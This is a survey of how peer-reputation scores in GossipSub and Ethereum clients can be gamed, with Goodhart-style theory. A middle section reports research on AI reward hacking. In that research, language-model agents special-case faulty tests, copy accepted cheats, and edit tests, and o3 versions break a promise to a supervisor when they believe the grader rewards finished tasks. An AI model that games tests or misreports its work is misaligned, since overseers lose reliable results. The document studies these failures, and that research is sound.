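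In December 2024, the security researcher alpharush (2024), in *nimbus-eth2*, traced the missing penalty for invalid messages in Nimbus to its topic weights, which the programmers had left at the default of zero for every topic except blocks and aggregates. A zero weight also cancels the delivery penalty and the bonuses, so a neighbour could withhold everything on the zero-weight topics without lowering its score. This violates Property 1 of Kumar and colleagues, because the score for those topics is always zero and good service on blocks keeps the total positive.

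To demonstrate the flaw, alpharush modified a copy of Prysm to send occasional junk messages in a private test network. Nimbus rejected the messages but never disconnected the sender. It did stop peering with the sender when the junk came in direct requests between peers, which Nimbus checks separately. The report proposes that Nimbus use non-zero weights, as Prysm does.

A score can also do damage when it works as configured. *Summary: Consensus Layer Networking (libp2p) Lecture* also covers a talk by a maintainer of Geth, another Ethereum program. The maintainer mentioned an incident on Holesky in which peer scoring hurt the network's recovery when explaining why the separate network that carries Ethereum's transactions has no reputation system by design. The summary doesn't explain what went wrong, but Li, Albrecht and colleagues' simulation of a quiet network shows one way a score can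 cut off honest peers.

According to *P2P networking #5* (2026), a record of a developers' call on 29 July, a developer planned to rework peer scoring in Prysm to make it easier to measure and observe, and to write a design document. Kumar and colleagues had taken the settings that failed two of their properties from Prysm, but the record does not connect the planned rework to that finding. It remains unclear whether any Ethereum program changed its score parameters because of the 2022 disclosure.

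These records contain unused scores, penalties caused by bugs, and a serious misconfiguration, but no case of an attacker withholding messages on the live network while keeping a good score. As of April 2025, the US agency CISA listed no known exploitation of CVE-2022-47547, the flaw that Kumar and colleagues proved.

### Why successful gaming is hard to see

The lack of a known attack is weak evidence that none has happened, because a peer that games the score well has a score like an honest peer's. In the earlier worked example, neighbour B forwards only five of every nine messages and has no delivery penalty. Anyone who searched A's records for neighbours with low scores would miss B and find the peers with bad connections instead.

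The file-sharing studies avoided this problem by using information from outside the score. Locher, Piatek, Sirivianos and their colleagues knew which client was gaming because they had written it. Lian and colleagues had a central log of all transfers but still caught mainly careless users. They note that a colluder could escape their search for repeated files by changing one bit in each copy. They also note that the search worked only because Maze had no defence against collusion, so its users had no reason to hide. Their count of 14 is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate, although they could not prove intent for any of the 14.

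GossipSub has no such log. Peers don't share or save the scores they assign each other, so a restart erases them. A withheld message also leaves little trace if another neighbour delivers it. If so many neighbours withhold it that it never arrives, the victim may be unable to detect that it existed.

A better field study would record each neighbour's deliveries by topic and publisher, instead of only its score, from several nodes at once. Comparing these records could expose a neighbour that forwarded a publisher's messages to one node but repeatedly failed to send them to another. This would work only if the attacker targeted one of the observing nodes. A neighbour that dropped a modest share of all messages at random would still be hard to distinguish from one with a poor connection.

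## Experiments with AI systems trained on a score

People usually game a peer score on purpose, by writing or modifying a program, but an AI system can learn an exploit during training without anyone looking for one. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the system tries many behaviours and an automatic grader gives each one a numerical reward. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviours more likely, regardless of why they scored well. If cheating scores better than honest work, the system learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

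Training can also strengthen habits that the reward does not measure. In a small demonstration in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward depended only on the quality of an action, not on a second trait. That trait still became more common when good actions tended to display it and rarer when poor actions did. It did not change if no action displayed it, so this kind of training can amplify an exploit only if the system sometimes tries it.

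Unlike records from running networks, these experiments let researchers withhold from training a better measure of the goal than the score, and compare the two as training proceeds.

### The rise and fall of the true reward

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in small artificial worlds, such as grids that an agent crosses to reach a goal. For each world they drew two random reward functions, R₀ and R₁, and treated R₀ as the true reward. They then mixed the two to make ten proxies per run:

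```
proxy = (1 − t) × R₀ + t × R₁,   with t between 0 and 1
```

Karwowski and colleagues measured the difference between each proxy and the true reward as an angle. A reward function is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. They removed the parts of each reward function that cannot affect how behaviours rank, then measured the angle between the two arrows. At an angle of zero, the proxy and the true reward rank all behaviours identically.

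They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, which made the agent's choices less random, and recorded the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 data points, the true reward rose at first and then fell. This happened more often when the angle was large. That rate depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real scores fail.

The explanation is geometric. All possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, in which each point records how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Training moves through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises the true reward fastest, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true reward may fall in the new direction.

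In an invented example, a cleaning robot has three hours. Cleaning a room thoroughly takes two hours, and tidying a room takes one. The score is the number of rooms cleaned or tidied, but the owner values a thorough cleaning three times as much as a tidying. The robot starts idle, and training at first increases both activities equally.

| Stage of training | Rooms cleaned | Rooms tidied | Score | Value to owner |
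|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The three hours are full | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| End | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Once the robot has no spare hours, it can raise its score only by replacing each thorough cleaning with two tidyings. The angle between the score and the owner's values is about 27 degrees.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping before such a decline. The trainer chooses the largest plausible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, and stops when

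```
gain in proxy per unit of change in behaviour  <  sin(θ) × length of the proxy arrow
```

With θ at 27 degrees, the right-hand side for the robot is about 0.64. The gain is 1.41 until the hours are full and 0.45 afterwards, so training stops at the owner's value of 4.

The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it reduced the reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ of the score. If the robot's owner actually values a tidied room twice as much as a clean one, the true reward is only 18 degrees from the score. The rule still stops training at the same point, where the value is now 3, though full training would have reached 6. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than θ.

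### The same pattern in language models

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar decline in a language model agent. The agent's training score rose to about 0.50, while its share of exactly correct answers on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. It had learned to look busy and to produce well-formatted answers that seemed well supported. Doubling the maximum length didn't help, which suggests that the reward itself caused the decline.

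The gap between the proxy and the true reward can also open much faster. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary training drove the proxy to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, and the true reward later collapsed. The paper proposes keeping changes to the model close to the direction of a clean training run. With this restriction, the true reward peaked at 0.541, and in one version it was still 0.529 after two passes through the data. A tighter restriction suppressed gaming more but left the model less room to improve.

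*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such declines to pressure that pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the grader. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

A flawed reward doesn't always lead to gaming, though. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that most models it tested had no strong tendency to exploit a flawed reward and could still improve when trained on it. Some began to cheat after first learning from examples that included cheating, but Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated even then.

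Models that learn to cheat may first learn about their grader. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models first became better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting the grader's verdict, and then at reasoning about exploits, all before cheating became frequent.

### Learning to please the grader

If a grader rewards exactly what developers want, a model that follows the developers behaves just like one that follows the grader. Covert flash attackers in GossipSub are hard to detect for the same reason: they behave like honest peers until they stop forwarding messages.

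*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If both copies switch to whatever they believe the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents gave users the opposite preference because a model that learns only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. The researchers also kept the grader's preference out of the prompt, where a model might recognise a test.

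Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results on the other two were mixed. The models' behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

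Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished tasks | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version can look very honest only when it believes that honesty scores well.

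Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the trained one for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the trained models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

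The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The documents might accidentally make one party more persuasive than another, but every version of o3 learned from the same documents, so this couldn't explain the growth.

### Accepted cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used released models with no further training and changed only what the agents saw of each other's work. The study is especially relevant to peers that reward each other because gaming spread among agents that rarely gamed the score on their own.

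Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as returning the expected answer for that test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents in teams could also read a file of their teammates' code, usually marked "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not.

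The table combines results from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
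| An unmarked cheat, with an honest agent's warning in the team chat | 20% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same warning | 82% |

A warning worked much better when the cheat had not been accepted, but rejection helped only partly. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Some agents also cheated without an example. In the first round, when the shared file was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated with that sentence, compared with only 4 of 68 team members without it.

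Other models behaved differently. When they could see one accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases, up from 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58%, up from 17%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were honest, and no code was marked as accepted. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the rate was 12% at the end. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying probably doesn't explain every case, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail. In the 12 networks, none of the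 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheating learned in training can spread to other models. They taught four open models about weaknesses in a test program, for instance that a solution could end the tests early and report success. They then rewarded the models for passing those tests, and all four learned to cheat. After seeing ten solutions from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of cases and GPT-5.5 in under 1%.

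Hu and colleagues also derived when a rare cheat spreads. Suppose each agent sees k accepted solutions, and a small share x of all accepted solutions are cheats. The chance of seeing one is about k × x. An agent that sees one succeeds in cheating with probability θ₁, and an agent that sees none solves the task honestly with probability u₀. The share of cheats among the next accepted solutions is then roughly

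```
x × (k × θ₁ / u₀)
```

Cheating grows if the factor in brackets is above 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, the factor is 0.625 when honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and 1.25 when they succeed 40% of the time. More honest success lowers the factor because it fills the pool of examples with honest work.

A cheating agent can also gain influence without any copying. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating model assign each task to one of four agents, based partly on the agents' past work and test results. Several coordinating models chose the cheating agent more often than they chose an honest version of the same agent.

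### Repairing a faulty reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried to correct a proxy instead of stopping the training. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Pair examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference agent, which can be mediocre.
3. Ask which behaviour in each pair is better.
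4. Learn a correction to the original reward that fits these answers.

The correction does not change the reward where it already ranks a pair of behaviours correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the correction tends to lower the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raise it for the better one. Raising it might just teach the agent to imitate the reference agent.

The method was tested in four simulations with known faults. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars raised it by blocking a ramp so that other vehicles couldn't join the highway. In another, the proxy gave more weight to the cost of diabetes treatment than to the patient's health. After the repairs, agents did better than the reference agent in all four simulations, and the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch.

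The repairs had limits. In the diabetes simulation, results eventually got worse when an agent trained on the repaired reward for much longer than it had during the repair. The researchers generated the answers in step 3 from the true reward, with some random error added. Real people might be less reliable, and in one simulation noisier answers led to worse results.

### What carries over to peer scoring

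The gap between score and delivery is likely to widen in networks too as operators optimise harder for the score. Most ordinary peers run unmodified software, so measuring them shows how a score performs under weak pressure. Under stronger pressure, a neighbour would forward only as much as the score requires, as strategic BitTorrent clients did. A close match between score and delivery among today's peers is therefore weak evidence of how the score will perform once operators start optimising for it.

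A successful way of gaming a peer score can also spread between operators, though probably by a different route. Vaid's agents could read the successful code and see that it had passed. GossipSub peers see neither their neighbours' code nor the scores that others give them, so a trick would more likely spread through published software, as BitThief did. The incentive to copy may also be weaker, because honest forwarding normally earns a good score, whereas no honest solution could pass Vaid's faulty test. That difference disappears where the score's settings penalise honest peers, as in the quiet network that Li, Albrecht and colleagues simulated.

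Vaid's result on warnings is harder to apply because all the warnings came from honest agents. In an open network, attackers could accuse honest peers.

Hu and colleagues' finding about task assignment may apply more directly. GossipSub gives mesh places to neighbours with high scores, so a neighbour that games the score gains influence over delivery even if nobody copies it.

Early stopping does not carry over to peer networks, because a developer can end training but a network can't stop its participants from optimising their scores. The nearest equivalent is to limit how much further optimisation can raise a score, as GossipSub does by capping the bonuses for time in the mesh and first deliveries.

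In the training experiments, the score and performance on the goal often improve together before the score stops tracking the goal, which gives developers time to notice the change. A peer may instead be hostile from the start, and an attacker who has studied the score can use the exploit immediately, without that warning.

A network's peer score can be repaired, but its developers would have to do it. They could compare scores with actual delivery on a test network and then publish new settings. Attackers would adapt to those settings, so the developers would need to test the settings against neighbours that keep changing their behaviour. The decline in the diabetes simulation shows why a repair that works at first may not last.

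## Theory: when raising the score cannot lower the goal

A developer who repairs a score one exploit at a time can't know whether any remain. A better score would never rise when a change in behaviour harms delivery. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this property and proves that few scores have it.

### Hackable pairs

Their definition compares policies, which are rules for how to act in each situation. One policy for a peer might be to forward every block and half of all transactions. Each policy has an expected value for the goal and another for the proxy. The goal and the proxy form a hackable pair if two of the available policies, π and π′, satisfy

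```
goal(π) > goal(π′)   and   proxy(π) < proxy(π′)
```

A proxy and a goal are unhackable if no switch from one policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the goal. Ties don't count, so an unhackable proxy can have equal values for policies that differ on the goal, or different values for policies that are equal on the goal.

Two kinds of unhackable proxy are uninteresting. A trivial proxy has the same value for every policy, so nobody can raise it. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies exactly as the goal does. That is ideal, but designers use proxies because they rarely have such a measure. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable proxies exist.

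### A slow honest peer and a fast dishonest one

One case where the score rises while the goal falls is enough to prove that a score is hackable, and Ethereum's 2022 settings allow one. In Kumar and colleagues' counterexample, a peer delivers almost nothing in two of five topics and still scores 8.29.

Compare it with an honest peer that has just joined. This peer forwards every message and meets every delivery threshold, but its connection is slow, and it has been first with only one message in each topic. That is possible because the delivery counter includes near-first deliveries, as a code comment in *peer score params* explains. After 10 units of time in the mesh, the honest peer's score is

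```
Blocks        0.8 × (0.0324 × 10 + 1     × 1)  =  1.06
Aggregate     0.5 × (0.0324 × 10 + 0.128 × 1)  =  0.23
Each subnet   1/3 × (0.0324 × 1  + 0.95  × 1)  =  0.33

Total         1.06 + 0.23 + 3 × 0.33           ≈  2.27
```

Mesh time counts a tenth as much in the subnets, so 10 units there give a P1 of 1.

The dishonest peer scores more than three times as high as the honest one. A peer whose mesh is too full keeps its top scorers, so it would choose the dishonest peer over the honest one.

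Some of the gap exists because the dishonest peer has been in the mesh longer. The third column below removes this advantage by giving the honest peer the same mesh times.

| Topic | Honest newcomer | Honest peer, equal mesh time | Peer that starves two topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 1.06 | 4.61 | 22.21 |
| Aggregate | 0.23 | 0.74 | −4.50 |
| Subnet 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 7.80 |
| Subnet 2 | 0.33 | 0.36 | −25.00 |
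| Subnet 3 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 7.78 |
| **Total, before rounding** | **2.27** | **6.65** | **8.29** |

The dishonest peer still wins. Its lead comes from first deliveries, which earn it 18.4 points in the block topic alone.

A peer with a fast connection could produce the same record as a peer with a slow one by waiting a moment before it forwards each message. Both kinds of behaviour are therefore available to the same machine, even though a slow connection isn't itself a policy.

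This score is hackable under any goal that prefers a small delay to a real risk of losing a message. A second objection is that someone might value the dishonest peer's faster service in three topics, but near-first deliveries arrive only slightly later, and Ethereum's deadline for a block is 12 seconds. A message in a starved topic may never arrive if the victim's other neighbours also fail.

### When a peer can vary its behaviour freely

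Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means the set includes some policy from which a peer can slightly change its action probabilities in any direction without leaving the set. For such a set, every unhackable pair is either equivalent or has a trivial member. One such set is the set of all stochastic policies, which choose among actions with fixed probabilities in each situation.

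Suppose a neighbour forwards a share x of the messages in a red topic and a share y of those in a blue one. The two topics matter equally, but the score gives red three times the weight of blue.

```
goal  = x + y
score = 3x + y
```

If the neighbour forwards 10 percentage points more of the red messages and 20 points fewer of the blue ones, its score rises by 0.1 and the goal falls by 0.1. With any other unequal positive weights, the neighbour could make a similar trade. Only equal weights prevent such a trade, and they make the score equivalent to the goal.

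Skalse and colleagues' general argument is simplest for policies that can depend on the past. If a non-trivial goal and proxy are unhackable, some policy is best on both measures and some policy is worst on both. A peer could choose between these two policies by flipping a weighted coin once, at the start. Every other policy has the same value as this coin flip for some weighting of the coin.

Suppose a policy's proxy value equals that of a mixture with a 70% chance of the best policy, but its goal value equals that of a mixture with a 40% chance. The policy is then better than a 55% mixture on the proxy but worse on the goal, so the proxy and goal form a hackable pair. To avoid this, the two percentages must be equal for every policy, which makes the proxy equivalent to the goal.

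This argument doesn't work for policies without memory, because a peer can't follow the result of a coin flip that it doesn't remember. Skalse and colleagues use the geometry of rewards for that case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more intuitive proof, which compares the small policy change that raises the goal fastest with the one that raises the proxy fastest. Where the directions of these changes differ, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the goal. If they are the same everywhere, both measures rank all policies identically.

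Karwowski and colleagues' experiments use the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and any angle above zero makes the pair hackable. Hackability makes harm possible but not certain, so their training runs often did no harm despite such an angle.

The theorem also applies if we raise the standard for peers. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds even when the only available policies are those within some small margin of the best score, or those that nearly always choose the same action in each situation.

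The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. GossipSub roughly meets these assumptions if the situation includes its rounded counters. The comparison of 2.27 with 8.29 does not depend on them.

### When a peer has few options

The result changes if the neighbour can only forward all or none of a topic's messages.

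| Topics forwarded | Goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Blue only | 1 | 1 |
| Red only | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

The score still gives red too much weight, but this only breaks a tie between two equally good policies and doesn't reverse any comparison. The score and the goal are therefore an unhackable pair, even though they are not equivalent and neither is trivial.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any goal, at least one unhackable proxy exists. Their proof gradually changes the goal until the ranking of two policies reverses. Just before the reversal, the two policies must tie, and a proxy with that tie is unhackable.

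The original condition was that at least two policies differ in how often they lead to each situation and action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the policies' visit counts must also not all lie on a single line. Along a line, any reward rises from one end to the other, falls, or stays constant, so two rewards that aren't constant must rank the policies in either the same order or the reverse order.

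The theorem guarantees only that *some* unhackable proxy exists, so a plausible one can still be hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't. If three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, cleaning the two less valuable rooms scores higher than cleaning only the most valuable one but is worth less to the owner. Similarly, if a peer serves each topic completely or not at all, equal weights would be safe only if no larger group of topics is worth less than a smaller one.

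A network would have to enforce any limit on behaviour, because a hostile operator can modify the program it runs. GossipSub instead lets a neighbour behave differently for each topic and message. Bundling red and blue messages would prevent a neighbour from serving only one topic, but peers that want only one topic would then receive traffic they don't need. A neighbour could still drop whole bundles at random.

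### How much harm a passing score allows

This definition counts a tiny reversal as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict", partly because training may never reach the harmful policies. They suggest ignoring small losses or weighting each reversal by the chance that it occurs in training.

The size of the loss also matters for peers, but the probability adjustment offers little reassurance against attackers, who can choose a harmful policy directly.

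A more useful measure for a peer network is the worst delivery a neighbour can provide and still pass. In the red and blue example, a neighbour that needs a score of 2 out of 4 can pass by forwarding two thirds of the red messages and no blue ones. With a cut-off of 3.9, the worst passing neighbour forwards all the red messages and 90% of the blue ones. The score is still hackable, but a passing neighbour can withhold at most 5% of all messages. The higher cut-off also excludes honest neighbours that lose a few messages, so it works only if good connections are common.

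Successful cheating can rise without a loss on the goal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes this distinction for language models trained on an automatic checker's verdicts. Suppose the checker accepts 40 of 100 answers, 38 of them correct, and after more training it accepts 60, 45 of them correct. The share of accepted answers that are wrong has risen from 5% to 25%, but correctness has also improved, so these two stages don't prove hackability. It would be proved if the number of correct answers later fell while acceptance kept rising.

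The same distinction applies to a mesh. The testbed attackers that dropped only 10% of messages made delivery faster, so their positive scores alone didn't show that the score had failed.

### Comparison with ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy by imagining ordinary behaviour and picking a measure that correlates with the goal there. Their definition therefore uses a base policy, which for a peer network could be the unmodified program. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. It is hackable if some policy that maximises it does worse on the goal than the base policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

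If the global terms are zero, any peer that reaches Ethereum's topic cap of 32.72 points has the highest possible score. Kumar and colleagues' settings allow a peer to reach the cap while nearly abandoning the aggregate topic. One way of maximising the score is therefore worse for delivery than ordinary forwarding, so the score is hackable by this definition too, as long as it correlates with delivery among ordinary peers. Without the cap, a peer would at least have to serve every topic to get the maximum score.

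But an attacker doesn't need the maximum score. A standard that covers only the top scorers would miss a silent Filecoin peer, whose score is positive but not among the highest.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that covers policies below the maximum:

```
true gain  ≥  (1/r) × ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D) )
```

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in its standard deviations. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new behaviour departs from the base policy. For each situation and action, the ratio is how often it occurs under the new policy divided by how often it occurs under the base policy. D is the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

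With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and D = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If a peer spends all its time on something that ordinary peers do 1% of the time, D is 99, and the proxy must rise by about six standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true gain. If ordinary peers never do it, the theorem doesn't apply.

Hostile peers are likely to fall into that last case, since honest peers have little reason to serve three topics very well while withholding messages from two others.

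A network could use the theorem by subtracting points for unusual patterns of service. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a similar restriction in five environments, and it improved the true reward over the base policy in each. Training without any restriction did worse than the base policy every time. In their diabetes simulation, restricting which glucose levels the patient reached worked much better than keeping each dose close to normal. The dose restriction didn't help because small changes in dosing added up to dangerous glucose levels.

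A peer would have to judge a neighbour's pattern of deliveries over time, because any single missing message looks ordinary. The penalty would also apply to honest peers with unusual connections.

### Strong, weak and benign Goodhart

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* asks what happens to the goal as selection by the measure becomes stricter. It treats the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and keeps only cases in which M is above a cut-off m. As m rises, there are four possible outcomes:

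- **No Goodhart effect.** The measure stays informative among the selected cases, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- **Benign.** The correlation between measure and goal falls to zero among the selected cases, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak.** The expected goal remains below some limit short of its maximum.
- **Strong.** The expected goal falls to its minimum.

The outcome depends largely on the tails of the goal G and the error ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They become rare very quickly in a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. If the goal and the error are independent, a heavy-tailed goal with a light-tailed error produces no Goodhart effect. If both are light-tailed, the effect is benign. A light-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error gives the weak form, because an extreme score is then more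 likely to come from a large error than from excellent service.

For a benign case, suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances 4 and 1. Before selection, the correlation between M and G is about 0.89. Among cases with M above 10, the correlation is only about 0.4, but the average G is more than 8. The measure ranks these top candidates less reliably, though all of them are very good.

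The strong form can occur when large errors tend to accompany poor performance. In the paper's example, the goal averages 1 before selection, and a low goal makes a large error more likely. With the parameters η = 1 and b = 3, the average goal among cases with M above 20 is about 1/400. The goal falls faster here if the error has a lighter tail, because a very large error then requires an even lower goal. The tails alone therefore don't determine how bad the result is.

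These forms describe selection among honest peers reasonably well. If speed and luck have light tails, a stricter cut-off still finds better neighbours.

They suit hostile peers less well, because attackers choose their own errors. The paper did not consider adversarial players. Suppose 990 honest neighbours have scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and ten attackers each reach a score of 25 before they start withholding. With a cut-off of zero, attackers make up about 1% of the accepted neighbours. With a cut-off of 20, they make up more than 95%, because fewer than one honest neighbour is expected to score that high. This happens even though the honest scores have light tails.

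### Rewarding the right kind of effort

Economists have studied a related problem in which the person being evaluated is selfish but not hostile. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. A stronger reward for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. If the employee would do some of everything without a bonus, a fixed wage may work better.

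In a peer network, the scarce resource is upload bandwidth. Suppose an operator can forward 100 messages a second and, without a score, would divide them evenly between two topics. If the score counts only one topic, the operator has a reason to move bandwidth there. Under the model, the remedy would be to measure both topics or weaken the reward. Turning topic scores off, as the OP Stack does by default, is an extreme way to weaken the reward. It relies on most operators forwarding messages anyway, and does not protect against those who want to disrupt delivery.

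In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) derived an exact test for whether a scoring rule can encourage a particular kind of effort. In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a student's test and homework scores. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers raises only the homework score.

Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each of two scores, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the other score alone. To match an hour of studying, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. Because that takes 80 minutes, the teacher can set weights that make studying the best choice. Equal weights work if scores rise in proportion to effort, but if the test counts for more than two thirds of the grade,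 cheating raises the grade faster than studying.

If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each score, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying would have the same effect. No grading rule could then make the student study, as long as higher scores never lower the grade and the student can always improve the grade by raising some score.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this in general. Let α(k,i) be the amount that a unit of effort on action k contributes to observed feature i. For a desired action j, they calculate

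```
κ = minimum of  Σ y(k)  over all actions k

subject to   Σ y(k) × α(k,i)  ≥  α(j,i)   for every feature i
             y(k) ≥ 0
```

κ is the least effort that can match one unit of the desired action on every feature. If κ is below 1, no rule of this kind can induce the action. If κ equals 1, a weighted sum can make the action an optimal choice, though other actions may be equally good. The total effort available affects the weights but not whether suitable ones exist.

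This test can show when a peer score needs better counters. In the earlier trick, neighbour B delivers messages it wrote itself. If B can make these half the size of ordinary messages, it can send two of them with the bandwidth of one forwarded message and be the first to deliver both.

| Use of the same bandwidth | Mesh deliveries | First deliveries | Other people's messages delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
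| Forward one ordinary message | 1 | 1/6 on average | 1 |
| Send two self-written messages | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With only the first two counters, B can match honest forwarding with half the bandwidth, so κ is 0.5. Any formula that rewards higher values of those counters favours self-written messages. Adding the third counter raises κ to 1, and a positive weight on that counter alone makes forwarding the better choice.

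Kleinberg and Raghavan's result on weighted sums assumes that agents always want a higher score, but a GossipSub attacker may only need a positive one. Once the attacker has enough points, better service in the topics it starves brings it no benefit. The result is therefore compatible with Kumar and colleagues' counterexample, where adding up topics let a peer starve two of them. A rule based on a neighbour's worst signal can therefore be useful even when a sum gives score-maximisers the right incentives. Ethereum's topic cap also breaks one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's conditions, since a peer at the cap can't gain from improving any delivery counter.

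*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) is closer to the mesh because its agents may not fully understand the classifier they face. They invest enough effort to pass it with reasonably high probability. A GossipSub neighbour doesn't see its own score either. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that hiding the rule is a robust defence, because decisions reveal information about it. A neighbour can learn about the scoring rule by dropping slightly more messages until a peer prunes it.

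These economic models don't include a benefit from causing harm. An attacker may be willing to use extra bandwidth to censor one publisher, so a score might not deter it even if honest forwarding is the easiest way to earn points. Even with a merely selfish operator, counting other people's messages works only if the operator can't publish its own under other identities.

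## Theory: duplicate and discarded identities

A score function rates identities, but one operator can have several and use some of them to raise the scores of others. An operator can also abandon an identity with a bad record and return under a new one, which is called whitewashing. Both tricks can defeat a formula that would otherwise reward the right behaviour, and both take little effort. In GossipSub, an identity comes from a cryptographic key, which any computer can generate almost instantly.

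### Telling two operators apart

In 2002, Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that a network without a central authority can't reliably exclude Sybil identities. A peer that wants to check for itself that two identities belong to different machines has to set them a task that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

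- A machine with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine that the network admits can run ρ identities.
- If a peer tests identities at different times, one machine can pass any number of tests, one after another.
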